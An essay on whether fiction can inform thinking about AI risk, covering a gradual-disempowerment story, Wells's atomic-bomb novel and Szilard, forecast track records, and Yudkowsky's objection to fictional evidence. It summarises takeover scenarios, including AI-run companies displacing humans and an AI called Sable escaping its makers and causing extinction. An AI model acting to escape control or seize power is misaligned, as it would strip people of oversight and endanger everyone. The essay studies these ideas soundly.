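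*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces a scenario of this kind to a flowchart. AI becomes capable, companies and governments use it widely, people lose their paid work, and then they can't afford what they need to survive. The paper classifies the risk as unintentional and caused by many agents, so most remedies would have to come late in the chain, in how a society introduces AI and provides for people without work.

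The flowchart and the story both end in hunger, but the people in the flowchart have no money, while the survivor in the cave is immensely rich.

That difference matters because the obvious reply to Kulveit and colleagues is about wealth. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online response, a critic finds the overall threat interesting and possibly plausible but calls the economic argument "unconvincing as stated". The critic argues that although people will stop earning wages, some will still receive a large income from capital they own, but concedes that only a small fraction of people would own it. Everyone else would depend on taxes or on the owners' generosity, so some readers of the paper expect a different bad outcome, in which its mechanism leaves a few people holding most of the power.

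The critic's point is stronger than it may sound, because a shrinking share of a fast-growing economy needn't make anyone poor. At the 21% a year in the story's headlines, an economy would be about 45 times larger after 20 years. If people by then owned only 2% of it, their share would still be worth about 90% of what the whole economy was worth at the start.

Food needs land, though, and the planet would have no more of it. People with a fiftieth of the spending power would be bidding for fields against companies with the rest, which is roughly what happens when the story's agricultural companies change industry. But someone unimaginably rich should be able to outbid a company that wants one field for a warehouse. For the survivor to starve, ownership rights must also have failed, perhaps because the companies never pay their owners or because no court will enforce a claim against them.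 L Rudolf L's list of assumptions leaves this out. The survivor hints at the reason by adding "I have no say in this new world", but doesn't explain it.

Defenders of the disempowerment argument doubt that ordinary people could easily hold a share of an entire economy while it was changing so fast. They also argue that competition might squeeze out companies that keep people involved. Suppose a person costs $5,000 a month and the same sum pays for five AI workers who are each as good. A company that spends $10,000 on one person and five AIs has six workers, while a rival that spends it all on AIs has ten. Investors will prefer the rival, even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks. But this example explains only why people would lose their jobs, which the critic had already granted. The companies would still have investors, who may well be human.

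Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a different complaint in *Why do we need social singularity*. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as if it developed by its own momentum and dragged society behind it. They describe feedback that makes matters worse, as when a weakened government fails to restrain companies that then weaken it further. They leave out feedback in the other direction, such as strikes, bans, new political movements or a general change in attitudes, so in their account society slides into catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

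The story does better than the theory here, because its people protest, campaign, legislate and revolt. Somebody quoted in the headlines also says "No choice but forward", which is an answer to Roland. But the opposition fails every time because L Rudolf L wrote it that way. Real opposition would succeed in some places and fail in others. Jedlička is probably right that this leaves many more possible futures than any one scenario describes, though the bad ones are not necessarily rare. Conflict can also speed up the handover to AI, since a country at odds with its neighbours may hand over more of its army and industry, and sooner.

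Evidence could settle some of this. One proposal is an index of how much influence people lose each year. It could track the share of revenue that companies earn from other automated companies, and how often people overrule an AI's decisions.

### Whether the story is a thought experiment

A thought experiment doesn't need characters or a plot, but several philosophers and critics think it is closer to fiction than this suggests. They disagree about what either can teach.

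John Norton, a philosopher of science, holds that thought experiments are arguments in disguise. They describe an imaginary situation and add colourful details that make no difference to the conclusion. In Galileo's example, someone believes that heavy stones fall faster than light ones. If a light stone is tied to a heavy one, it should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair also weighs more, so it should fall faster. It can't do both, so the belief is wrong. We can learn this without dropping any stones because, Norton says, we have deduced a contradiction from things we already believed. When a thought experiment gives us a good reason to accept its conclusion, that reason is the argument, which we could write out without the colourful details.

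*A Disneyland Without Children* can be written out too:

1. Companies run by AI outcompete companies run by people.
2. They therefore come to control nearly all production.
3. They pursue targets, such as profit, that only roughly match what people want.
4. They can keep meeting those targets by trading with one another.
5. People eventually can't obtain the land and materials they need to live.
6. Laws, shareholders and revolts fail to stop this.
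7. Therefore people die out while the factories keep running.

Alice, Charlie, the Blight and the toys have all gone, and the conclusion is the same. The commenter's objections fit Norton's account well, because the question about customers was an attack on step 4 and the question about shareholders was an attack on step 6. Writing the argument out also shows how much it asks for. Someone who gave each of the six steps a 70% chance, supposing that the earlier ones had already happened, would give the whole chain about 12%. (Extinction could of course come about in other ways, so this would not be the chance of losing control to AI.)

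On this view, the story gives no support to its conclusion, though it may have helped people find the argument. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, separates finding ideas from supporting them. Bakshi uses speculative fiction to discover candidate requirements for any general intelligence, but keeps one only if at least two independent fields of research support it. Under a rule like that, L Rudolf L's closed loops would be a candidate, and economists would have to supply the support.

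Some philosophers think Norton discards too much. Catherine Elgin argues that fiction can advance our understanding by exemplifying features of the world. A paint sample is rectangular, weighs a few grams, and came from a particular shop, but it exemplifies only its colour, because that is what we use it to show. A laboratory experiment similarly removes whatever would hide the effect, and Elgin thinks a novel can do the same. Its events never happened, but they can share a feature with real events, and the novel makes that feature easier to see.

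The furniture message is one of the story's best examples of a procedure that has outlived its purpose. Every word of it is helpful, but it has no living sender or recipient. Most readers will have met such a procedure, if only in an automated letter thanking them for a call they never made. No step in the numbered argument conveys the idea as quickly. A reader who has seen it in the story may start to notice it at work, which is useful whether or not the story could come true.

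The message doesn't show how common empty procedures are, or how far they could spread before somebody stopped them, just as a paint sample doesn't show how many houses are that colour. Exemplification also works best when readers can compare the example with the real thing. They can do that with present-day bureaucracy, but there is no automated economy yet to compare with the one in the story.

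In the 1970s, the literary critic Darko Suvin defined science fiction as the literature of cognitive estrangement. His definition has long been used to defend science fiction as a source of knowledge, though that was not his purpose. Estrangement, an idea he took partly from the playwright Bertolt Brecht, makes familiar things look strange so that we stop taking them for granted. Cognition separates science fiction from fantasy. The author introduces something new, which Suvin called a novum, and works out its consequences in a way that a reasoning person could follow.

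By Suvin's standard, L Rudolf L's story is pure science fiction. Its estrangement comes from two puzzled outsiders, who list our phones, cars and soft toys as if they were finds from a tomb, and the reader takes some time to recognise the dead civilisation as our own. The novum is the company with no people in it, and the story uses headlines to follow its consequences one at a time.

Cognition is the weaker half of the definition. Another critic, Carl Freedman, pointed out that much recognised science fiction rests on bad science, and proposed that a "cognition effect" defines the genre, meaning the rational attitude a text takes towards its own inventions. This surely describes the books more accurately, but it also means that a story can show every sign of careful reasoning and still be wrong. L Rudolf L's story feels rigorous because its satellites are at the correct altitude and its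 sum for the Blight is correct, but neither detail has any bearing on whether shareholders would save themselves.

Alice and Charlie are in the position Amodei wished for, because they have found another civilisation that built advanced AI and left an account of how it died. The toys, the skeleton and the video are evidence for them, since a different history would have left different remains. L Rudolf L invented everything the rovers find, however, so none of it is evidence for the reader. The disks come with a dictionary and the cable traffic is unencrypted because the plot requires it (Charlie calls whoever built the network idiots). Readers did help the author find a mistake about the furniture, but only by reasoning from the story's own premises.

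## The World Set Free: a novel that anticipated the atomic bomb

Nobody can yet compare *A Disneyland Without Children* with a real automated economy, but we can check some older stories against what happened. The best-known success is *The World Set Free* (Wells, 1914), which described atomic bombs 31 years before anyone exploded one. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, had read the book. If fiction has ever taught anyone about a dangerous technology before it existed, this case ought to show it.

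### What Wells predicted

Wells took his physics from the chemist Frederick Soddy. He dedicated the novel to Soddy's *Interpretation of Radium* and acknowledged that it owed long passages to that book's eleventh chapter. Early in the story, a professor named Rufus shows an Edinburgh audience a bottle containing 14 ounces of uranium. He tells them that its atoms hold at least as much energy as 160 tons of coal, but release it very slowly as they decay, and that nobody knows how to hurry them. (Fission, which nobody had discovered in 1914, would get several times more out of the same bottle.)

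In the novel, a chemist called Holsten discovers how to release atomic energy in 1933, when he makes a speck of bismuth explode. Practical uses take another twenty years. A world war follows in 1956, atomic bombs destroy the major cities, and the surviving leaders meet at Brissago and set up a world government.

Wells was right that atoms hold enormous energy, that people would learn to release it, and that they would use it for both industry and war. He was wrong about the bomb itself. According to the entry on *The World Set Free* on Kris Yotam's wiki, his bombs are lumps of an invented element, Carolinum, and have no more force than ordinary high explosive, but they keep exploding. Their intensity halves every 17 days. A real atomic bomb releases nearly all its explosive energy in a tiny fraction of a second. Wells's scientists also get their energy by speeding up ordinary decay rather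 than from a neutron chain reaction, which Wells could hardly have thought of, since physicists didn't discover the neutron until 1932.

In a preface he added in 1921, Wells congratulated himself on foreseeing the alliances and opening moves of the First World War, which began within months of the novel's publication. But he also wrote that "the misses in the story far outnumber the hits". He had set the war in 1956 partly to give his chemist time to work and partly, he supposed, to hedge and avoid shocking sceptical readers. He had imagined "a sort of epidemic of sanity" among rulers leading to a world government, but in 1921 he saw a weak League of Nations instead.

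### What Szilard took from the novel

In *England 1933*, a transcript of his recollections, Szilard says that he read the novel in Berlin in 1932. It impressed him greatly, but he regarded it as fiction and didn't wonder whether such things could happen. The following year, after fleeing Germany for London, he read in the newspapers that Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had called the industrial use of atomic energy "moonshine". He was still pondering this as he crossed a street and realised that if some element split when it absorbed one neutron and gave off two, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction.

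The two neutrons would split two more atoms, which would release four neutrons, and so on. After about 80 doublings, more atoms would be splitting than there were in Rufus's bottle.

This account depends on Szilard's memory decades later, and others have since added details. Szilard could date the moment only to August, September or October. *Moonshine*, the opening chapter of Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, dates it to 12 September and describes the weather. UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb* says that the exact spot is unknown, and the BBC's *The man who dreamed of the atom bomb* points out that Szilard told the story in two versions. Scientific American's *Leo Szilárd, a traffic light and a slice of nuclear history* ties the novel more closely to the discovery than Szilard did. In its version, he has just heard Rutherford lecture, and the idea that Rutherford dismisses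 is one made famous by Wells. Szilard's own account doesn't place him at the lecture or say that Rutherford mentioned Wells.

So did the novel suggest the bomb to him? Wells would have liked to think so, since in his prelude the first storyteller is a Stone Age man who claims to have snared the sun, and fiction begins by "pointing a way to achievement". Szilard's recollections support this only weakly. He read the book and did nothing about it for a year, until a physicist's denial set him thinking. Perhaps he wouldn't have bothered with the denial if he hadn't read Wells. But Soddy had published the basic idea before Wells used it, and Szilard was already talking about atomic energy in 1932. He told Otto Mandl, who had brought Wells's books to German readers, that if he wanted to save mankind he would probably go into nuclear physics, because only atomic energy could take people out of the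 solar system. (He may have got that from Wells too. His account doesn't say which came first.)

The novel's effect is much clearer in what Szilard did next. In the spring of 1934 he applied for a patent that set out the laws of a chain reaction, including the idea of a critical mass, the amount of material needed to keep one going. He says he knew what a chain reaction would mean "because I had read H. G. Wells". He didn't want the patent to become public, so he assigned it to the British Admiralty, since only the government could keep it secret. Brin's claim that fiction can prevent disasters needs evidence of this kind, though keeping a patent secret is much less than preventing a war.

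### What came from physics

Wells could not tell Szilard which element to use, or whether any would work. Szilard's first candidate was beryllium, because its published mass suggested that it had enough energy to break into two other particles and a neutron. But beryllium turned out to be stable. The physicist Hans Bethe later found that the published mass of helium, which the calculation relied on, was wrong.

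Szilard then wanted to hire somebody to test all 92 elements, which he thought would cost £2,000. Chaim Weizmann, a chemist and the Zionist leader, tried to raise the money but couldn't. Patrick Blackett, another physicist, had already told Szilard that he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England, though he might in Russia. Szilard didn't learn that the element he needed was uranium until after Otto Hahn discovered fission at the end of 1938.

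Experts still disagreed about the odds. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how Szilard took the idea to the physicist Isidor Rabi, who asked Enrico Fermi about it. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" When Rabi pressed him, Fermi said he meant that it was a remote possibility, then put the odds at 10%, which Rabi didn't consider remote. Fermi's estimate depended on his understanding of neutrons and could not have been derived from Wells's novel.

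In August 1939, Einstein signed the letter that he and Szilard sent to President Roosevelt. It warned that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and it cited recent experiments by Fermi and Szilard in America and Frédéric Joliot in France rather than Wells's novel. Roosevelt responded by setting up an Advisory Committee on Uranium.

### Dismissing an idea because a novelist had it first

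Yudkowsky and Soares draw a lesson from that letter in *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, on the same website. They imagine a Roosevelt who had first met nuclear bombs in Wells's novel and therefore dismissed Einstein's warning as science fiction. He would have been wrong about the most important weapon of the century, for a reason that had nothing to do with uranium. Science fiction authors aren't prophets, they write, but "they also aren't anti-prophets whose words are guaranteed to be wrong." They recommend ignoring fiction in nearly all cases and looking at the technology itself. (That advice also covers the opposite mistake, the usual complaint about *The Terminator*, of treating a story as something that happened.)

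The Roosevelt example is hypothetical, but Szilard comes close to being a real one. He was a trained physicist and unusually alert to danger (he had kept two packed suitcases in his Berlin room), yet when he read the novel's description of atomic war in 1932, he treated it as fiction.

Once Roosevelt had the physicists' reasons from Einstein's letter, Wells's novel should not have made him think an atomic bomb was more or less likely to work. Wells's decision to write about atomic bombs in 1913 did not depend on how uranium behaves when a neutron hits it. Novelists describe many impossible things, so an invention we know about only from a novel should start with low odds, but Roosevelt had the physicists' reasons as well.

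The novel did contain some real information, because Wells had read Soddy. A reader in 1914 could have learned from it that a serious chemist thought atomic energy might be usable, though they could also have learned this from Soddy's own book. By 1933 Rutherford, who was more eminent than Soddy, was looking at similar evidence and predicting that nothing would come of atomic energy.

### How often science fiction authors are right

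People remember *The World Set Free* for its atomic bomb. Suppose that novelists of Wells's time described a hundred new weapons and engineers later built three of them. Every article about prophetic novels would mention those three, and a reader who knew only the articles would think the novelists could predict the future. Failed predictions are easy to forget, even spectacular ones. The *Big Issue* recounts that Isaac Asimov predicted in his story "Everest" that no climber would ever conquer the mountain, and that the story came out seven months after Hillary and Tenzing had reached the top.

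Measuring how often such authors are right requires counting their misses as well. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether long-range forecasts about AI deserved any trust, so he asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions of Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb reported the results in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022), and Karnofsky discusses them in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He chose the three because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, a title they earned for how entertaining they were, not for their accuracy.

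Arb gathered 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three authors' non-fiction, and pulled out every prediction it could find by text search and by hand. The scorers marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. They also noted whether it was about technology alone or about technology's effects on the economy or culture, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Karnofsky then counted only predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. The table shows how many were correct out of those marked correct or incorrect.

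| Author | All predictions | Technology only | Difficult (4 or 5) | Difficult, technology only, with a definite date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 5 of 6 |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 6 of 11 |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) | 0 of 1 |

Karnofsky thinks Asimov did best. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use their phone screens to study documents and read books. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke foresaw that satellites would let us contact friends without knowing where they were, but in 1949 he expected robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. Heinlein's successes include predicting that there would be no time travel. He said in one place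 that we would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that we would have conquered it.

Karnofsky judged the three mediocre but not hopeless, which he thought was good enough to justify taking more careful forecasts about AI seriously. That seems a reasonable reading of the table, but the table is weak evidence. The three writers gave no probabilities. Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually filled in the average for that writer's dated ones. If the ambiguous predictions count as failures, the overall scores drop to 35%, 40% and 28%. Nobody knows what score an ordinary thoughtful person would have got. Difficulty ratings are supposed to help with this, but they rely on people today judging what was obvious in 1950. Leech often smirked at a claim and then realised that it had come true under another name.

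A few months later, the blogger Dan Luu published a much harsher assessment of a different group, the well-known futurists on a Wikipedia list. He put Patrick Dixon's accuracy at 10%, Ray Kurzweil's at 7% and Michio Kaku's at 3%, and found several others too vague to score. Only Kurzweil also appears in Karnofsky's post, which cites two earlier assessments and calls his record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu objects that this rating counts "weakly true" predictions as true. The two men also used different lists of Kurzweil's predictions, but it's hard to be confident in a grading method when one careful person gets "fine" and another gets 7%. Luu did find better forecasters, such as the engineer Steve Yegge at 50%, and thought they succeeded because they knew their fields deeply. He admits that he picked them from memory, so selection is a problem there too.

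Jonny Spicer, of the forecasting group Sage, has since tried to automate the scoring. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, he gave a language model one newspaper article by Asimov in which Arb had found 14 predictions. The model found ten of them and gave seven the same score as Arb. The model's scores had generally been harsher than Arb's, and Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring them closer, so the agreement is less reassuring than it seems.

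The biggest limitation for anyone interested in novels is that Arb never used fiction as a source. It scored what the writers said in essays and interviews, where they were at least supposed to be saying what they expected. A novelist has other reasons for putting an event in a book, as Wells did when he delayed his war and had sanity spread among his rulers. Someone could score novels too, but would first have to decide which events the author meant as predictions.

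So Wells's success is no reason to think the next novelist's scenario is more likely. Of the four jobs, this case best supports tracing consequences. Wells took a chemist's premise and followed its consequences as far as ruined cities, and Szilard used that part of the novel. In 1934 Szilard had the wrong element and no proof that any would work, but he already knew why the patent had to be secret.

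## The Terminator, The Matrix and the objection from fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky complains that people treat fiction as evidence about AI, whereas Szilard treated a novel about atomic war as only a novel. In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he reports that when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time people first asked about the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He would answer that he tried not to generalize from fictional evidence. Some people laughed, and others defended the comparison.

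The defence of citing the films is reasonable on its face. Nobody claims that they are true, and a science fiction author has at least tried to picture the future, so starting again from nothing may seem wasteful. Yudkowsky gives several reasons, of varying strength, for starting again anyway.

### Why a story is not a forecast

His first reason is that stories don't contain probability distributions. A forecaster can spread belief over several outcomes, but a storyteller has to choose one, even when the characters are uncertain. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story in which Bob Merkelthud enters an alien spacecraft carrying a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% probability and a black discus from the ruins of Stonehenge with 45% probability. The remaining 5% covers outcomes too minor to list.

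One reader mentioned once trying to write a story by the rules of a role-playing game. Yudkowsky replied that choosing events at random doesn't help. A stock market analyst needs to be able to say that the market has a 60% chance of going up and a 40% chance of going down. Rolling a ten-sided die, getting a seven and announcing a fall doesn't convey those odds.

Another reader pointed out that programs for the board game Go could judge a position by playing many random games from it to the end and counting the wins. A thousand novels might work the same way if their authors drew plots at random from the futures that could really happen. Novelists don't choose plots that way, and the reader didn't think novels were a good sample either.

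After giving Bob a weapon, the author must keep making choices for 300 pages, down to the colour of somebody's earrings. When we then refer to the whole story by a short title such as *The Matrix*, hundreds of separate guesses start to look like one idea.

### The 100-bit example

Yudkowsky says that anyone who begins by asking whether AIs will put us into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has jumped to a "100-bit proposition" without the 98 bits of evidence that would make it worth considering. A bit of evidence, in this sense, is an observation with a likelihood ratio of 2, so it doubles the odds. Several bits multiply together:

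new odds = old odds × 2^(number of bits)

Suppose the capsule scenario starts with odds of 1 to 2^100, or roughly 1 to 10^30. It takes 98 bits of evidence just to make the scenario worth arguing about, by raising the odds to 2^98 to 2^100, which is 1 to 4, or a probability of 20%. Seven more bits multiply the odds by 128, to 32 to 1, or a probability of 97%.

Searching for one person among the world's eight billion works in much the same way. About 31 well-chosen yes-or-no questions would narrow the list to four people, and two more would identify the right one. A detective who began by picking a name from the phone book and asking "Did she do it?" would have skipped nearly all of that work, even if everyone then debated the answer fairly.

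The figure of 100 is only an illustration, and the bits in a film would be hard to count, but a more detailed scenario does need more evidence to support it. "AI will take power from humans" leaves out the capsules, the simulated city and the machines' reason for keeping anyone alive, so it is far more probable than the plot of *The Matrix* before any evidence is considered. The 100-bit argument is therefore strong against a film's whole plot but much weaker against a broad idea within it. Yudkowsky's own position depends on this distinction, since he believes the broad idea.

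### The question a film sets, and the planet it seems to come from

A film may influence which questions people ask about AI even if they reject its whole plot. According to Yudkowsky, *The Matrix* brings to mind robot armies that defeat humans after a long struggle, so people ask who would win and who ought to, rather than how many different kinds of mind an AI could have or how much depends on the way its builders start it off. Journalists asked him whether the future would be like the film *2001* or the film *A.I.* He compares this to asking whether the government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich, as if there were no other options.

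Experts may make this mistake too. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a London think tank's report for policymakers, Eden (2016) complains that critics of AI risk often attack the plots of films when they mean to attack what researchers have proposed. Some even attribute those plots to writers who have rejected them. Skynet is malevolent, whereas most of the researchers worried about an AI that was indifferent to people. (Eden also observes that the machines in *The Matrix* farm humans for electricity, although a human body produces about as much as a potato and costs far more to keep.) Eden wanted people to take AI risk seriously, so he isn't a neutral witness, and his examples of misattribution are two press articles. The difference between malevolence and indifference may also matter less than he thinks. The forum writer skluug, who was happy to tell the public that the worry is Skynet,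 presumably cares more about humans losing control than about the machine's motive for taking it.

Yudkowsky also suggests that viewers seem to think of *The Terminator* as the history of another planet, similar to ours. They don't treat it as prophecy, since nobody who had seen the films hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, when the nuclear war was due. But if he says "Suppose we build a very smart AI", someone will object that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, in the same tone they would use if it had led to nuclear war on Alpha Centauri.

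The argument that only fiction can show how AI turns out is uncomfortably close to treating fiction as evidence. Amodei wishes he could ask another civilisation how it survived, but astronomers haven't found one. A film has the same form as the missing record, because it shows a civilisation, an invention and what came of it. We could easily mistake the film for that record without noticing.

Under the test in the essay *What is Evidence?*, something counts as evidence if it would have been different had events gone differently. A real report from Alpha Centauri would meet this test and be very valuable, but the makers of *The Terminator* would have made the same film whether AI was going to lead to nuclear war or universal prosperity.

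Yudkowsky has made the mistake himself. In a discussion of whether linking brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, somebody said that the novelist Vernor Vinge apparently didn't think so, and cited Tunç Blumenthal, who is the most advanced traveller in *Marooned in Realtime* but isn't especially powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was treating events in a novel as evidence.

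He decided he could have said that Vinge wrote Tunç that way, perhaps because it matched what Vinge expected and perhaps for some unrelated reason. He allows that this choice deserves appropriate weight as evidence, a small concession that fiction isn't worthless. Vinge was a mathematician who had thought hard about the subject, and his plots might sometimes follow his expectations.

This plot probably doesn't tell us much. John Cramer, a physicist and science fiction writer, discussed Vinge's novel in the Foresight Institute's nanotechnology newsletter, *Foresight Update No. 8* (1990). The novel's characters were in suspended animation when a great technological change emptied the Earth. Cramer points out that this meant Vinge didn't have to describe the change beyond a few obscure hints. A traveller with all his hardware might have explained too much or solved the murder too early.

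It is unclear how often people reason from films as if they were history. Yudkowsky relies on his own conversations, and one commenter complained that he never estimates how common the fallacy is or how much harm it does. Psychologists have measured how vivid scenarios affect people's estimates, which is a better guide than anyone's memory of conversations. Yudkowsky thinks the worst harm is that other people's stories come to mind so easily that we stop imagining anything for ourselves, which has little to do with whether we believe them.

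### Good-story bias

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, asks when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without another civilisation to replace it. He thinks this may be much more probable than human heroes driving off an invasion of monsters or robot warriors, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. He calls the resulting error good-story bias: we overrate the outcomes that make entertaining stories and neglect the rest.

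Films could greatly distort viewers' sense of which AI disasters are likely. Suppose that half of all possible AI disasters are over before anyone can respond and the other half involve a long fight. If screenwriters turn 1% of the first kind into films and 20% of the second, films about long fights will outnumber films about quick disasters by 20 to 1. A viewer who judges by what comes to mind will think a quick disaster very unlikely, though it is as likely as a long fight.

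Simply expecting AI disasters to happen faster, or slower, than they do in films wouldn't correct for the films' influence. Bostrom thinks films leave out sudden disasters. L Rudolf L wrote *A Disneyland Without Children* partly because he thought stories about AI were mostly about sudden takeovers and that slow disasters bored people. They can both be right, because a thriller needs an enemy and enough time to fight it. The extinction Bostrom describes allows no time to fight, and a slow loss of control involves no particular enemy.

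For other distortions, Yudkowsky refers readers to a list that the economist Robin Hanson published on his blog in 2006. Hanson was in fact quoting Cramer, from the same essay in the Foresight Institute newsletter. Cramer's subject was nanotechnology, but most of his points apply to any powerful technology:

- A story needs tension, and a technology that can do almost anything destroys it, so authors keep their inventions weaker than the real ones might be.
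- Readers need to recognise the world they are reading about, so authors extend a few present trends and leave most things alone.
- Good characters require a small cast, while real technological revolutions have thousands of important participants.
- Characters can't be much more intelligent than the person writing them.

The last of these is especially awkward for stories about AI, because an author can say that a machine is far cleverer than any human but still has to think of everything the machine does.

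Cramer's best example of the small cast is *Copernick's Rebellion*, Leo Frankowski's 1987 novel about genetic engineering. Two men develop the technology with their own money and give away seeds that grow into houses. The economy collapses, thousands die in the fighting that follows, and the world becomes an idyllic anarchy. Cramer calls the novel perhaps the bravest attempt to show such a technology changing a whole society, but he thinks Frankowski avoided many of the real problems by giving all the power to two clever and lucky men.

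Serious analysis can also be wrong. Cramer wasn't writing a story, so none of these constraints applied to him, but he wrote with some confidence about the nanotechnology revolution, which he expected to make factories obsolete. Although he gave no date, factories are still in use 36 years later.

Yudkowsky thinks that correcting for known distortions wouldn't be enough. Even if we could remove them all from a story, we would have only a single story and no idea how probable it was.

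### What a reader can still learn

Science fiction can still be useful despite this objection. One commenter on *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* says that people who never read any tend to picture the future as the present with silver jumpsuits and jetpacks, because they haven't seen many other versions. There may also be few alternatives to science fiction. Hanson says in *The Economics of Science Fiction* that most discussion of the more distant future seems to happen there, because academics avoid the subject for fear of being taken for sloppy wishful thinkers.

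The most careful reply came in 2010 from Wei Dai, a computer engineer and LessWrong writer, who distinguished insight from evidence. He agreed that fiction might not provide much evidence, but he thought it could provide insight, and he credited one work from 1992 with several insights that had greatly influenced his life. He argued that people need insight because their brains are limited. A logically omniscient reasoner, which already knows every consequence of everything it knows, would have thought of every idea in every novel, but it would still need evidence to learn whether it rained last night.

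Learning a mathematical proof ought to change what we believe, even though it involves no new observation. For example, we can prove that there is no largest prime number. If we multiply together the primes in any finite list and add one, no prime on the list divides the result exactly, so the list must be missing at least one prime. Everyone who knows what a prime number is already has all the information this proof requires, yet most of us would never have thought of it.

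A story can supply an idea in the same way, even one from the franchise Yudkowsky complained about. One LessWrong reader got an early notion of an agent that pursues a goal efficiently from the T-1000, the killer robot in *Terminator 2*, and thinks this may have helped them later understand the idea of an optimising process that isn't like a person. The same reader noticed that a real T-1000 would have killed its target the first time it had a clear view.

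Wei Dai's distinction fits oddly with the 100-bit example, in which singling out the right claim takes nearly all the work. A novel that states the right claim seems to save us that work, but it doesn't supply the 98 bits of evidence. This doesn't matter for the prime numbers, because anyone who hears the trick can check it in a minute. A reader who gets the idea of an AI takeover from a novel can't check it so easily and must find out whether the evidence exists. The novel does help by showing the reader what to look for, but Wei Dai warned that limited minds can also mistake distractions in fiction for insights.

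*Learning from counterfactuals*, a LessWrong post from 2020, suggests that fiction can provide evidence about the reader, whose reaction to invented events is real and could have been different. The post's example is a scene from *Doctor Who* in which Vincent van Gogh travels to 2010 and hears a museum curator praise his work. The author found the scene moving and learned something about their own motivations from it. Imagined disasters can be useful in the same way, because our reactions to them help us decide which futures we would work to prevent.

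A commenter on that post saw a danger in this. A novelist who wrongly believes that X leads to Y might write a book in which the hero does X, Y follows and everyone is happy. Readers may be right to conclude that Y would be good, but if they conclude that X is a good idea, they have accepted a false claim about cause and effect. Any propagandist who can guess what readers want can exploit this. In practice, it's hard to separate the judgment about Y from the belief about X. One man commented under Yudkowsky's essay that the television series *Battlestar Galactica* had changed his views on the rights of AI systems, though he admitted that the series was unrealistic. Human actors play many of its robots, which more or less settled the question before he considered it.

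People who write about AI also have to decide when to mention fiction. One commenter was writing a paper on whether self-replicating killing machines might explain why we see no other civilisations, and wondered whether to mention the berserkers, Fred Saberhagen's fictional machines of this kind. The commenter decided to credit Saberhagen with the concept and move on, and suggested as a rule of thumb that a story should be cited only if it contains something directly relevant, there is a valid reason to credit it, and mentioning it won't bias the discussion too badly.

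The third condition is the difficult one, because fiction can bias people in both directions. The commenter thought a vivid example could make one risk seem too likely. But some of the audience at the commenter's talk on berserkers didn't take the subject seriously, apparently because it sounded like science fiction.

### Yudkowsky's own stories

Yudkowsky has since written a lot of fiction, including a very long and popular novel in which Harry Potter learns to think like a scientist. Someone who reread the 2007 essay ten years later found the irony "delicious". That seems unfair, since the essay objects to treating fiction as evidence, not to writing it. Two works from 2025 are a better test of whether he treats fiction as evidence himself, because they are stories about AI, or very nearly, and he uses them to make an argument.

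The first is part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares. It tells the story of an AI called Sable, which escapes its makers' control and eventually causes human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as one way things could go. They don't claim to know the details, but they do claim to know something about how it ends, because they think an ending can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, a beginner playing chess against the world's best program can't predict its moves but can safely predict that it will win.

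The 100-bit example supports them up to a point. Any one detailed path through the future has a tiny prior probability, but an ending shared by a vast number of paths could have quite a high one. The website for *If Anyone Builds It* applies this to the far future. It calls the details a "hard call", but says it is easier to predict that somebody will eventually rearrange most of the matter in the universe for some purpose. One spacefaring civilisation anywhere would be enough to start this, just as one self-replicating microbe was enough to fill the Earth with life.

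But Sable's story ends with everyone dying. The easier call would also be correct if our own descendants filled the universe, a possibility the website mentions. To predict that everyone dies, we also have to believe that AI systems will have goals of their own, that those goals will differ from ours in ways that matter, and that nobody will stop the systems in time. The book argues for such claims elsewhere. The case for the ending depends on those arguments, and the story doesn't strengthen it. The chess comparison has a similar weakness, because we have records of many games between strong and weak players but none between humanity and a superintelligence.

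The Sable story is useful to readers who can't imagine how a computer program could hurt anybody, because it shows them one possible way. But they may also fixate on that example and conclude that there is no danger because they found a flaw in chapter eight.

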